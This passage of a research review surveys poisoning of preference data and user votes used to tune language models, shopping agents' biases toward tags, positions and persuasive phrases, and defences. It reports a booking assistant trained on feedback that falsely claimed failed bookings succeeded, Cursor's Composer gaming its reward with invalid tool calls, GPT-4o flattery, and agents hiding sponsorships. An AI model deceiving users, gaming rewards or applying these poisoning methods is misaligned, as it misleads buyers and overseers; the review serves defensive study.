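Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can greatly change a model's behaviour. But their own formula predicts that the first 0.1% of poisoned data adds almost nothing in this example. The formula also underestimates the effect on Qwen-1.5-14b. At a 3% poisoning rate, it predicts that about 6.5% of answers will mention Tesla, roughly a tenth of what the main test found.

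Learning a false preference doesn't always change what a model writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted the PoisonBench training procedure and poisoned 10% of the pairs to make models express negative views about AI. The attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. The measurements suggest that the models learned to favour the poisoned answers over the alternatives in the training pairs, but that this preference carried over only partly to answers they wrote themselves. A shift in scores is therefore weaker evidence of harm than a shift in recommendations.

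### How many labels an attacker needs

Experiments show that particular attacks work, but they can't rule out a cheaper one. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* approaches the question mathematically for an attacker who adds new pairs. In the case of single answers to prompts, the theory gives a number of added pairs that is always enough to poison a linear reward model and the language model trained on it:

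(λ‖ω‖² + 2n‖ω‖) / 0.28.

Here n is the number of honest pairs, ‖ω‖ is the size of the weights in the reward model the attacker wants, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. If ‖ω‖ is 1 and n is large, the result is about seven false pairs for every honest one.

This is an upper bound, and real attacks may need far fewer pairs. The theory also covers an attacker who wants to control the model's overall behaviour, whereas Wu and colleagues moved a single item. An upper bound can't show how many pairs an attacker needs, although Yang and colleagues cite the result as showing that the number needed is proportional to the size of the original dataset. The theory includes a lower bound for direct preference optimisation, which grows with the squared distance between the starting model and the target. However, the formula subtracts the number of honest pairs, so for a large dataset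 the lower bound can fall below zero and guarantee no protection.

Yang and colleagues derive the minimum number of existing labels an attacker must flip. Let G be the size of the push needed to hold the model at the attacker's target, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. No flip can push by more than 2β, so an exact attack needs at least G / (2β) flips. One of their methods for choosing the flips repeatedly picks the one that best matches the direction of the remaining push, then subtracts its effect.

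In a small test with 50 real comparisons, this method found all seven flips that Yang and colleagues had planted, in about a seventh of a millisecond. A more exhaustive method found the same seven in 0.7 seconds. They had built the problem so that a solution existed, but an actual attacker couldn't count on there being one.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* gives a method for reducing the number of label flips an existing attack needs. It works because only the labels' combined effect on the features matters. If the features are fixed and labels may take fractional values, finding the equivalent set of labels with the smallest total change is a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. Rounding those values to actual flips introduces some error.

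The researchers started from an attack that flipped 5% of labels to make answers longer. On a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, their method needed 8% to 13% fewer flips, depending on the language model. On one with 160,800 comparisons, it needed 20% to 30% fewer, but the attack with fewer flips was also less effective there. For the smallest model, the increase in answer length fell from 55% to 27%. The method did not reduce the number of flips on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, because the models had more features than there were training examples. Attackers can reduce the number of flips most on large datasets with repetitive content.

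### Guarantees and their cost

A certificate proves that no attack below a given size can succeed, whichever method the attacker uses. Yang and colleagues derive one from the formula for the combined push of K flips. If reaching the target requires a larger push than K flips can produce, an attack with K flips is impossible.

Duplicated comparisons weaken this protection. The coherence μ depends on the most similar pair of comparisons in the dataset, so a single duplicate raises it to 1, and the certificate then has to cover the case where all K flips could push the same way. Yang and colleagues offer another version, based on the dataset as a whole, that may still help, but both versions apply only to a specified target and a simplified model.

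*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies language models against poisoning by dividing the preference data into 20 parts. In the basic method, a separate model is trained on each part and the models vote on the output, so one poisoned pair can corrupt only one vote. When the attacker could poison one pair, this method guaranteed that the first 20 to 26 tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer would stay harmless. The guarantee shrank to 8 tokens as the number of pairs the attacker could poison grew.

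The largest budget in these tests was nine pairs. PoisonBench altered 3% of the same public dataset, or about 4,800 pairs, so the guarantees are still far too small to rule out attacks of the size researchers have already tested.

Other defences are meant to limit damage rather than prevent it entirely. One is Trim-K, Yang and colleagues' method, which discards the K most influential comparisons. They tested it on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, which they call a severe stress test, and measured how far the trained model departed from one trained on honest labels.

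When the attacker flipped the 48,000 most influential labels, Trim-K reduced the departure from 0.155 to 0.018. This was the ideal case for the defence, because Trim-K removed exactly the labels the attacker had flipped. Against an attacker aiming for a particular target, Yang and colleagues combined trimming with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This combination gave a departure of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

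At lower poisoning rates, the defence can distort the model more than the attack does. The owner must choose K without knowing how many labels are false. If K is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the model loses more honest data. *TPO* (2026), another robust version of direct preference optimisation, also focuses on heavy poisoning, testing rates of 10% to 40%, well above the 0.3% to 5% at which Wu and colleagues' best attacks on the chatbot data and the Amazon neural network succeeded.

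Methods built for random mistakes offer little protection against deliberate ones. Fu and colleagues tested rDPO, a version of direct preference optimisation designed for noisy labels, against their swapped-answer attack. Scores fell by an average of 28.6 points, compared with 30.0 for the ordinary version. Another variant, IPO, limited the fall to 22.7, perhaps because it is less prone to overfitting the training labels. This is consistent with the Amazon result, in which the neural network that matched every training label was easier to attack.

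Cleaning the comparisons doesn't help a shop that downloads a reward model someone else has poisoned. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines models in which a single meaningless token reverses the order of preference. It uses sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into simpler components, to look for the fault inside the trained model, and then tries to correct it.

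## User votes that retrain a language model

Most sellers would find it much easier to vote on a chatbot's answers than to bribe annotators or infect other people's devices, because providers invite all their users to click thumbs up or thumbs down. Some providers train on these votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) shows in simulated training that one ordinary user can change what a model tells everybody else.

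The attacker is a user who controls only the prompts and the votes. A vote can only reinforce or discourage an answer the model has already produced, so the attacker writes a prompt that gives the model a true statement and a false one and asks it to pick between them at random. The attacker then upvotes the false statement when it appears, or downvotes the true one. After the provider trains on these votes, the model is more likely to favour the false statement, even when answering people who never saw the prompt.

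### Why the false answer should appear only sometimes

The experiments mainly use Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a form of preference tuning that learns from single votes instead of comparisons. For each vote, training tries to reduce the quantity

1 − σ(fβ(r − z)).

Here f is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote. The score r, the same log ratio that direct preference optimisation uses, rises as the answer becomes more likely than it was at the start. The term z measures how far the model has moved overall, β again controls how closely the model stays to its starting behaviour, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes an answer's probability up after an upvote and down after a downvote.

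The attacker has nothing to upvote if the model never produces the false statement in response to the prompt, and if the model always produces it, the probability is already close to 1 and an upvote can't raise it much further.

Suppose the prompt allows only two answers and the false one appears with probability p. At the start of training, an upvote on the false answer pushes the model towards it with a strength proportional to 1 − p. The attacker can cast that vote in a share p of conversations, so the average push per conversation is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Also downvoting the true answer whenever it appears doubles the average push.

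The change also has to carry over from the attacker's strange prompt to ordinary questions. In a second version of the attack, the prompt ends with a question other users might ask, so that the training example looks more like a normal conversation.

### How well the attack worked

Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on 2,000 examples. In the first tests, 10% of the examples were poisoned with claims about invented animals. The rest came from a public collection of rated answers and stood in for honest votes. The researchers then gave the model questions with two possible answers and recorded how often it assigned the higher probability to the planted one.

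The first experiment tested how much false knowledge preference tuning could plant if the attacker wrote the training data directly. The model favoured the planted answer on 97% of questions in one test and 93% in another, compared with about 5% before training. Its score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

An attacker who could only prompt and vote did less well:

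| What the attacker planted | Poisoned examples | Honest examples | Planted answer favoured before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, basic prompt | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animals, question added to the prompt | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure computer code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

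A model with no preference would favour the planted answer on about half of the two-choice questions. At 51%, the basic attack had therefore removed the model's preference for the harmless answer without creating a clear preference for the false one. Adding the question did create a clear preference for the false answer.

In the financial news test, Hilel and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples from zero to 1,000 and trained 240 models for each combination of poisoned and honest data. The smallest number of votes with a statistically significant effect was about 100. Increasing the honest examples from 2,000 to 10,000 cut the poisoned share from 33% to 9% but weakened the attack by only 12 percentage points. The number of false votes therefore seems to matter more than their share, at least at this scale. They also write that a few hundred votes are enough to make a model produce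 insecure code, although their code test used 2,000.

An attacker can more easily influence which of two answers a model chooses than what answer it writes. Hilel and colleagues found only weak effects when they asked open questions instead of offering choices and had a second language model judge the answers. The attack was also less effective when they replaced KTO with direct preference optimisation and kept the base model, datasets and poisoning rates the same. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, which found a similarly limited effect, offers a possible explanation. Direct preference optimisation widens the gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one, but it can do that without making the preferred answer likely.

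### What would carry over to a shopping assistant

None of the planted claims recommended a product. The closest was a false headline that Apple had cancelled production of the iPhone 17. The model was small, the training was simulated, and Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that providers may already have filters that would stop the attack. The honest data also did little to offset the attack. Zephyr had already trained on that collection, and its examples were unrelated to the planted claims, so few or no honest votes contradicted those claims.

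A live service would also have far more honest votes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of a million answers from Meta's chatbot, 100,000 of which had received a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. A hundred false reactions would make up 0.01% of that dataset, compared with nearly 5% of a dataset with 2,000 honest examples. Nobody has shown that 100 votes would still have an effect. But Meta's users gave a Love reaction to only about one answer in 1,000, so a hundred false reactions would match the number of honest ones that about 100,000 answers receive. If few of those answers concerned kettles, false votes could still make up most of the evidence about kettles.

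The basic mechanism would also work on any shopping assistant that trains on thumbs-up ratings, and a seller might not need an odd prompt to get varied answers. If an assistant already recommends different kettles on different occasions, the seller can keep asking for a good kettle and upvote only the answers that name its own kettle. The votes would cost almost nothing, whereas a fake verified review costs the seller the product and various fees.

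*PoisonBench* has shown that preference tuning can plant brand names in a model's answers, but its attacker rewrote the training answers. It is unclear whether votes alone could do the same. An assistant that looks up current listings could correct a false claim about a kettle's price, but not a slight preference for one of several similar kettles. If the platform uses a seller's votes only to personalise that seller's own assistant, they won't affect other shoppers.

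Amazon encouraged shoppers to rate answers from Rufus, the predecessor of Alexa for Shopping, with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and promised to keep improving its models. That does not establish whether the votes become training data. Amazon says Rufus also drew on several language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Any training on the votes might therefore affect only some of them.

### Distortion from sincere votes

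Sincere votes probably helped push the April 2025 update to GPT-4o towards flattery. OpenAI said the update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish a test that separated the effect of the votes from the other changes.

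The standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time and concedes that one default personality can't suit them all.

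Han and colleagues measured the influence of votes more directly. They trained a reward model to predict Love reactions, then used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety to train three versions of a chatbot. The versions differed only in the weight given to predicted Love reactions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
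|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a Love reaction (a heart) at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers that say goodbye are about twice as likely to get one. The version that gave these reactions the most weight learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, sometimes in several replies in a row. Both versions trained on Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. This would make a shopping assistant less useful, because the answer to a question about budget or kitchen space often determines which product fits.

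The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Shoppers who vote on a recommendation for a kettle before it arrives would have the same difficulty, because they can judge the recommendation's tone but can't yet judge the kettle.

### The booking assistant

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when users can't see whether an assistant has done its job. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool returns an error that the user doesn't see. The users, simulated by a language model, tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error.

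Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO, treating the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as upvotes and the lowest-rated sixteenth as downvotes. The assistant learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded. In other conversations it carried on as if it had never tried to book, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. A user who arrives at a hotel without a reservation is worse off by their own standards, even though they rated the conversation highly.

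The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. The experiment's design may have encouraged this, because the tool's error message included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error, and discouraging the user is one way to comply. Because the tool failed every time, the experiment shows that votes can teach such behaviour but not how often they would.

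A separate test used therapy-like conversations to see whether feedback from a few users could teach a model harmful behaviour without changing how it treated the rest. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, but the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and treated the others normally. In another test, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, it learned to tell them apart by their favourite colour. A shopping assistant with access to customers' purchase histories would have many more clues for telling users apart. Public tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little or no change after training.

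These users were simulated, but the coding company Cursor has reported similar problems with real ones. Cursor trains its model, Composer, on users' responses to the model's work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company originally discarded examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to avoid low scores by sending invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor found both problems and changed the scoring.

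### What providers disclose

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company may train on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, unless the user opts out. Even then, if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. By default, it doesn't train on data from business customers. The page doesn't explain how OpenAI weighs votes or screens them for manipulation.

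Cursor discloses more about its process. It can release a retrained version of its Composer model as often as every five hours, after running automated tests. Such short cycles leave little time to investigate a suspicious pattern of feedback. Cursor bases part of the reward on the edits Composer makes, but it doesn't give a full list of the user responses that count toward it.

Meta's researchers tried to filter out reactions that favoured unsafe answers, but this helped only slightly. They kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. That might stop the chatbot from learning to give dangerous advice from votes, but a safety reward wouldn't penalise it for favouring a particular brand of kettle.

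### Filtering and checking votes

The simplest defence is to limit how many votes count from each account. If a provider counted at most five votes per account on any one product, an attacker who needed 100 votes would need 20 accounts. The best evidence for such limits comes from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found in an offline simulation that roughly 1,000 votes could change the ranking. The site already had rate limits, bot protection and detection of malicious users, and it was adding logins and a test to tell people from bots. The paper's analysis indicates that these measures make an attack on the ranking substantially more expensive, but the study didn't test whether they protect a model that trains on votes.

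A provider can also wait until several unrelated users have voted the same way before it trains on the preference. This would stop a single account with unusual opinions, but it would also discard much honest feedback. At Meta's rate of one reaction per 1,000 answers, a kettle that came up in 10,000 conversations would collect about ten reactions, so a provider that required 20 independent voters would learn nothing about it. The rule also wouldn't protect against sincere mistakes, such as those of the booking assistant's users, who would agree because none of them could see the error.

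A provider could check the conversation when deciding whether to trust a vote. In Hilel and colleagues' attack, the prompt already contains the sentence that the attacker later upvotes, so a provider could ignore votes on answers that only repeat the user's words. This filter would not catch a seller who asks ordinary questions until an answer mentions its product, then upvotes that answer.

A small set of trusted judgements can help find bad feedback that isn't apparent from any single vote. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how much each training label helps or hurts a reward model's performance on trusted examples. The method resembles the calculation that Wu and colleagues' attacker used to choose which labels to flip. It detected labels biased towards long or flattering answers better than the alternatives tested, and worked with as few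 as 50 trusted examples. But those examples have to cover the relevant subject, so a set designed to expose flattery would probably miss votes meant to promote a brand.

Tests of the finished model can also miss such problems. General knowledge scores didn't reveal Hilel and colleagues' attack, and OpenAI's evaluations missed the flattery because none of them measured it. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials go well.

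A shopping platform could ask its assistant the same product questions before and after retraining and compare how often each brand appears. If retraining raised a brand's share of recommendations from 10% to 15%, comparing about 700 answers from each version would detect the change about 80% of the time. The platform would then have to find out whether the brand's products had improved or someone had manipulated the votes.

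## How shopping agents respond to sponsored tags, ratings and reviews

A shopping agent's purchases can become feedback for later recommendations, but the experiments so far measure only what steers a single choice, not learning. In each trial, an agent starts afresh, chooses from a page and stops.

### A mock marketplace with shuffled listings

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop called ACES. The agent gets a screenshot of eight listings in two rows of four and names the one it would buy. Its instructions describe it as a personal shopping assistant for someone with no particular requirements. The listings come from Amazon and cover eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The shop has no product pages, so the agent sees star ratings and review counts but not the reviews themselves.

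For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products' positions, randomly gave some a "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or "Only X Remaining" tag, and randomly altered prices, ratings and review counts. Good products were no more likely than poor ones to get a tag or a high position, so any difference in how often agents picked the tagged products comes from the tag.

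Allouah and colleagues then fitted a choice model that extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two options to eight:

P(agent picks product j) = exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)).

The score U adds up the effects of a product's position, tags, price, rating and number of reviews, plus a constant for the product's own appeal. The table shows how often an agent would pick a product after a single change, if it picked that product 10% of the time before. The researchers reported the figures for the "Sponsored" tag, the "Overall Pick" tag and the rating, and the others follow from their fitted model.

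| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Add an "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3 | 19.9 | 42.6 |
| Add an "Only X Remaining" tag | 9.3 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4 | 20.3 | 16.0 |
| Double the number of reviews | 12.9 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Raise the price by 10% | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27.4 | 24.0 | 13.5 |

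The scarcity tag had a statistically reliable effect only on Gemini. The "Sponsored" tag made all three models less likely to choose a product, but advertising can still increase the product's share because it also buys a better position. If an advertisement moves the product from the bottom row to the top and adds the tag, its share rises from 10% to about 25% with Claude and 20% with GPT-4.1. With Gemini it rises only to 11%, because the tag cancels most of the benefit of the better position.

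GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini all favoured the top row, but each preferred a different position within it. With eight identical products, the fitted model predicts that GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left product 37% of the time. Claude would pick that product only about 11% of the time and would most often pick the second in the row, at 27%. Gemini would most often pick the third, at 20%. The position effects remained when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain text list, and when they told the agent to ignore position.

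A model update can also change these biases suddenly. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and sales shifted substantially between products that had not changed.

Some of the agents' choices were bad for the buyer. When listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time. When the only difference was that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials. Both mistakes were less common when the difference in price or rating was larger.

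In a later poster on the project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues name three newer models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview). As in the earlier work, they report that sponsored tags lower selection, platform endorsements raise it, and position effects differ by model.

### Rewriting a description for the agent

Sellers control their own descriptions, so Allouah and colleagues tested whether a second AI agent could improve them. The seller's agent saw the page and every product's sales share, then rewrote one product's description without inventing features. The buying agents made 200 choices before the change and 200 after, with the products in the same shuffled positions both times.

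The new description raised the product's share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. It made no statistically significant difference in 18 of the 24 combinations of category and model. In the other six, the gains ranged from 9 to 23.6 points, with the largest for an iPhone cover when Gemini was choosing. A seller can't tell in advance whether its product will benefit, but trying a new description costs almost nothing. It is also legal if the description is accurate, and it adds no false feedback to the platform's records.

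### Ratings and persuasive phrases

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave the agent a simpler choice but let it read full product pages. Their system, ABxLab, alters a web page just before the agent receives it. The agent has two similar products open in separate tabs and must put one in the basket. On some trials, one page carries an extra sentence, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that the review site Wirecutter had named it a top pick. The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models and gave 30 people the same choices for comparison.

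The table shows how much each feature raised the chance of picking a product, in percentage points. The last column comes from trials in which both products had the same rating and price.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Added sentence | Added sentence, all else equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
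| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | – |

Most of the agents seemed to work down a list of criteria. They chose by rating if the ratings differed, then by price, and relied most on the added sentence when the products were otherwise equal. With equal ratings, Llama 4 Maverick was 93 percentage points more likely to pick the cheaper product. Small differences in price or rating were enough to sway the agents, and larger ones had little further effect. People were far less consistent than most of the agents, though the human figures are rough and only the added sentence had an effect on people that was clearly different from zero.

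This reliance on ratings makes fake reviews more valuable. For a product with 45 reviews and an average of 4.4 stars, like many of those promoted in the Facebook groups, nine more five-star reviews would raise the average to 4.5. In the mock marketplace, a rise of 0.1 stars raised GPT-4.1's chance of picking a product from 10% to 20%. The agents' purchases would also be orders from real customers, so a filter that looks for fake accounts would probably not remove them.

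Order effects were less consistent. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the first product it saw, while most models tended to choose the second when ratings were equal. Wadi and Ma (2026) offer a partial explanation, based on 7,000 sessions with five models and a comparison with data on real shoppers. Position affected the agents' final choices mainly when the models used little reasoning. Agents were also less likely to view low-ranked listings, but this effect was smaller than in people. Because the user or developer may have changed the reasoning setting, a platform can't assume that even a single model has a fixed position bias.

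### What a seller's sentence is worth in money

Counting how often a phrase wins has a drawback. If two phrases both win every time, the count can't show which is stronger. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, published in October 2026, get round this by making the product with the phrase more expensive until the agent picks it only half the time. The price-equivalent is

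PE = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ 1/2,

where g is the price premium and S(g) is the share of trials in which the agent still picks the dearer product. A price-equivalent of 13% on $130 headphones means that one sentence offsets about $17.

The agent saw two products with matching ratings and specifications, and one description contained the added sentence. Buecheler and colleagues used six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. They raised the premium in steps from 0% to 26%, and ran 24 trials per pair at each step, with the persuasive sentence on the first product in half of them. The main audit covered 113,472 trials and seven language models, with GPT-4o as the reference. The researchers also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. These are the results for headphones, as a percentage of the price:

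| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Best-selling, with over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 | 2.0 |
| Number one, with over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Nine in ten buyers keep it (the rival's listing states that one in ten returns it) | 22.3 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

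At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the product with the scarcity warning 95% of the time, and the one described as kept by nine in ten buyers only 72% of the time. But a premium of less than 2% cancelled the warning's effect, while the effect of the other claim withstood a premium of 22%. An audit that only counted how often each product was picked at equal prices would have ranked the two claims in the wrong order. The last row is also the clearest case of wording alone affecting the choice, because the two listings state the same fact. A claim about 100,000 customers, by contrast, may tell a buyer something useful if it is true.

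The audio experts' endorsement was worth only about 2% on a coffee machine, while an endorsement from experts suited to the product was worth almost 22%.

The price-equivalent can be low even when the sentence influences a model's choices. Claude Sonnet generally preferred the headphones that audio experts recommended when prices were equal, but it was so sensitive to price that a 1.6% premium was enough to change its choice. By contrast, Amazon's Nova Micro barely reacted to price and still picked the products with the strongest claims when they cost more than twice as much as their rivals.

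In the mock marketplace, Allouah and colleagues similarly estimated the value of an "Overall Pick" tag at 65% of the price for GPT-4.1, 92% for Claude and 138% for Gemini. These figures are much higher than those from matched pairs, partly because the products differed in more than price. With GPT-4.1, a 10% price rise cut a product's share from 10% to about 8.7%, whereas GPT-4o, choosing between two identical products, picked the one that cost 10% more only 1% of the time. The price-equivalents from matched pairs may therefore understate what a phrase is worth in a real shop, where few products are identical.

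### Why agents recommended sponsored flights

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton and the University of Washington, seems to contradict the finding that agents avoid sponsored products. It tested 23 models by April 2026. A user asked for help choosing between two similar flights, and the one from a sponsoring airline cost about twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

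The agents in the two studies had different jobs:

| | Mock marketplace | Flight booking |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the agent works for | A buyer | A travel site |
| How it learns of the sponsorship | A tag on the listing | The site's standing instructions, which encourage it to favour certain airlines |
| What it knows about revenue | Nothing | That the site has sponsors, and in a follow-up test, the commission rate |
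| What the researchers measured | The effect of adding a tag | The share of recommendations that went to the dearer, sponsored flight |

A buyer's agent has reason to treat a "Sponsored" tag as a mild warning, since it shows the seller paid for the position. The travel site's agent has a request from its operator about sponsored options. Differences between models can't explain the conflict, because the flight study and the marketplace poster both include GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

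Wu, Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of instructions directly by telling the agents to serve only the customer, only the company, or both equally. Most models recommended the sponsored flight least often when told to serve only the customer and most often when told to serve only the company. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often whatever the instruction, sometimes in over 90% of trials even when told to serve only the customer, and Claude Opus 4.5, without extended reasoning, recommended it less often in every case.

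The commission seems to have mattered less than the request itself. In the follow-up test, the researchers told the agents that the commission was 1%, 10% or 20% and that the customer's wealth was between $400 and $200,000. The models responded more consistently to the customer's wealth than to the commission. In the main test, they recommended the sponsored flight to users who appeared well off 64% of the time and to those who appeared poor 49% of the time.

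In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2026 with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two from OpenAI. Only three of the 12 recommended the sponsored flight in more than half of trials, although the average for the open-weight models was 47%. Two recent models had the highest rates, Qwen3.5-9B at 81% and Qwen3.6-35B at 73%. In an early run, the model that judged the answers ran out of space before giving a verdict, so the sponsored rate appeared to be only 4.7%.

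Maier and colleagues also found that when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell from 47% to 1% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for OpenAI's. Stating a preference can also help. In ABxLab, telling the agent that the user didn't trust expert recommendations almost eliminated the effect of an expert's endorsement.

The latest release date given for any model in the flight and marketplace studies is April 2026, so their figures don't describe the leading models of late 2026. *A Cue's Hidden Price* is more recent, but its main model, GPT-4o, is much older.

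### When many agents share a bias

One agent's odd preference has little effect on a recommender that learns from millions of orders. Many of human shoppers' odd preferences cancel out, but agents that run on the same model share theirs. Their purchases therefore give the recommender correlated feedback, and adding more of these agents doesn't average the bias away.

Suppose 1,000 shoppers use agents based on GPT-4.1, and every agent sees the same page of eight equally good kettles. If the agents chose at random, each kettle would get about 125 orders, give or take 10 or so. With the position bias from the mock marketplace, the kettle at the top left would get about 374 and the one at the bottom right about 43. A recommender that counts orders would treat the top-left kettle as almost nine times as popular as the bottom-right one, though the two are equally good. It would then keep that kettle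 at the top left, and the next 1,000 agents would again order it most often.

The usual correction for position, dividing orders by views, wouldn't help here. Each agent received the whole page, so all eight kettles have 1,000 views, even the last one, which people may never scroll down to. The platform would need to know how strongly each model favours each position, and that can change when the model is updated.

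Correlation also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If every pair among n choices has a correlation of ρ, the choices are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating an average. With a correlation of just 0.05, 1,000 orders carry about as much information as 20.

A mix of models would cancel only some of the biases. Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini favour different columns, but all three favour the top row, high ratings and the "Overall Pick" tag. If a platform awards that tag partly on sales, agents' purchases could keep it on the same product indefinitely. Most shoppers on Amazon are likely to use Amazon's own agent, which would make purchases there more alike. If the platform's agent also favours sponsors, the purchases it recommends can look like customers' own preferences in the sales record, just as human clicks on sponsored listings can. Customers may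 not know that a recommendation is sponsored. In the flight study, when a user had asked for a different airline and the agent brought up a sponsored one anyway, it failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time.

No one appears to have publicly measured this loop. The marketplace, ABxLab, price-equivalent and flight experiments all end with the agent's choice, and none trains a recommender on the results. The nearest evidence comes from Allouah and colleagues, who report in their December 2025 revision that agents often favour a few products and ignore others entirely. In the earlier version, two of the eight staplers, from Amazon Basics and Arrow, got no sales. Researchers could test the next step in the mock marketplace by ranking its listings by previous agents' purchases, repeating this for many rounds, and comparing the outcome with a shop that kept shuffling its listings.

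A platform could limit the problem by recording which orders came from agents and giving them less weight in training. Its own agent's orders are easy to identify, but those from outside agents that browse the site like ordinary visitors are harder. Returns and ratings from the people who receive the products offer another check, because they reflect the buyer's experience rather than the agent's choice. However, they arrive weeks later, and a product that no agent buys will not get any.

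## False histories and likes that change what one user or agent is shown

In profile pollution, an attacker adds false entries to one person's record of views, searches and purchases to change what that person is shown. According to *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021), this affects the recommender when it is choosing items for that person, whereas the many fake accounts in a shilling attack affect it earlier, during training.

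### How a web page could add to someone's history

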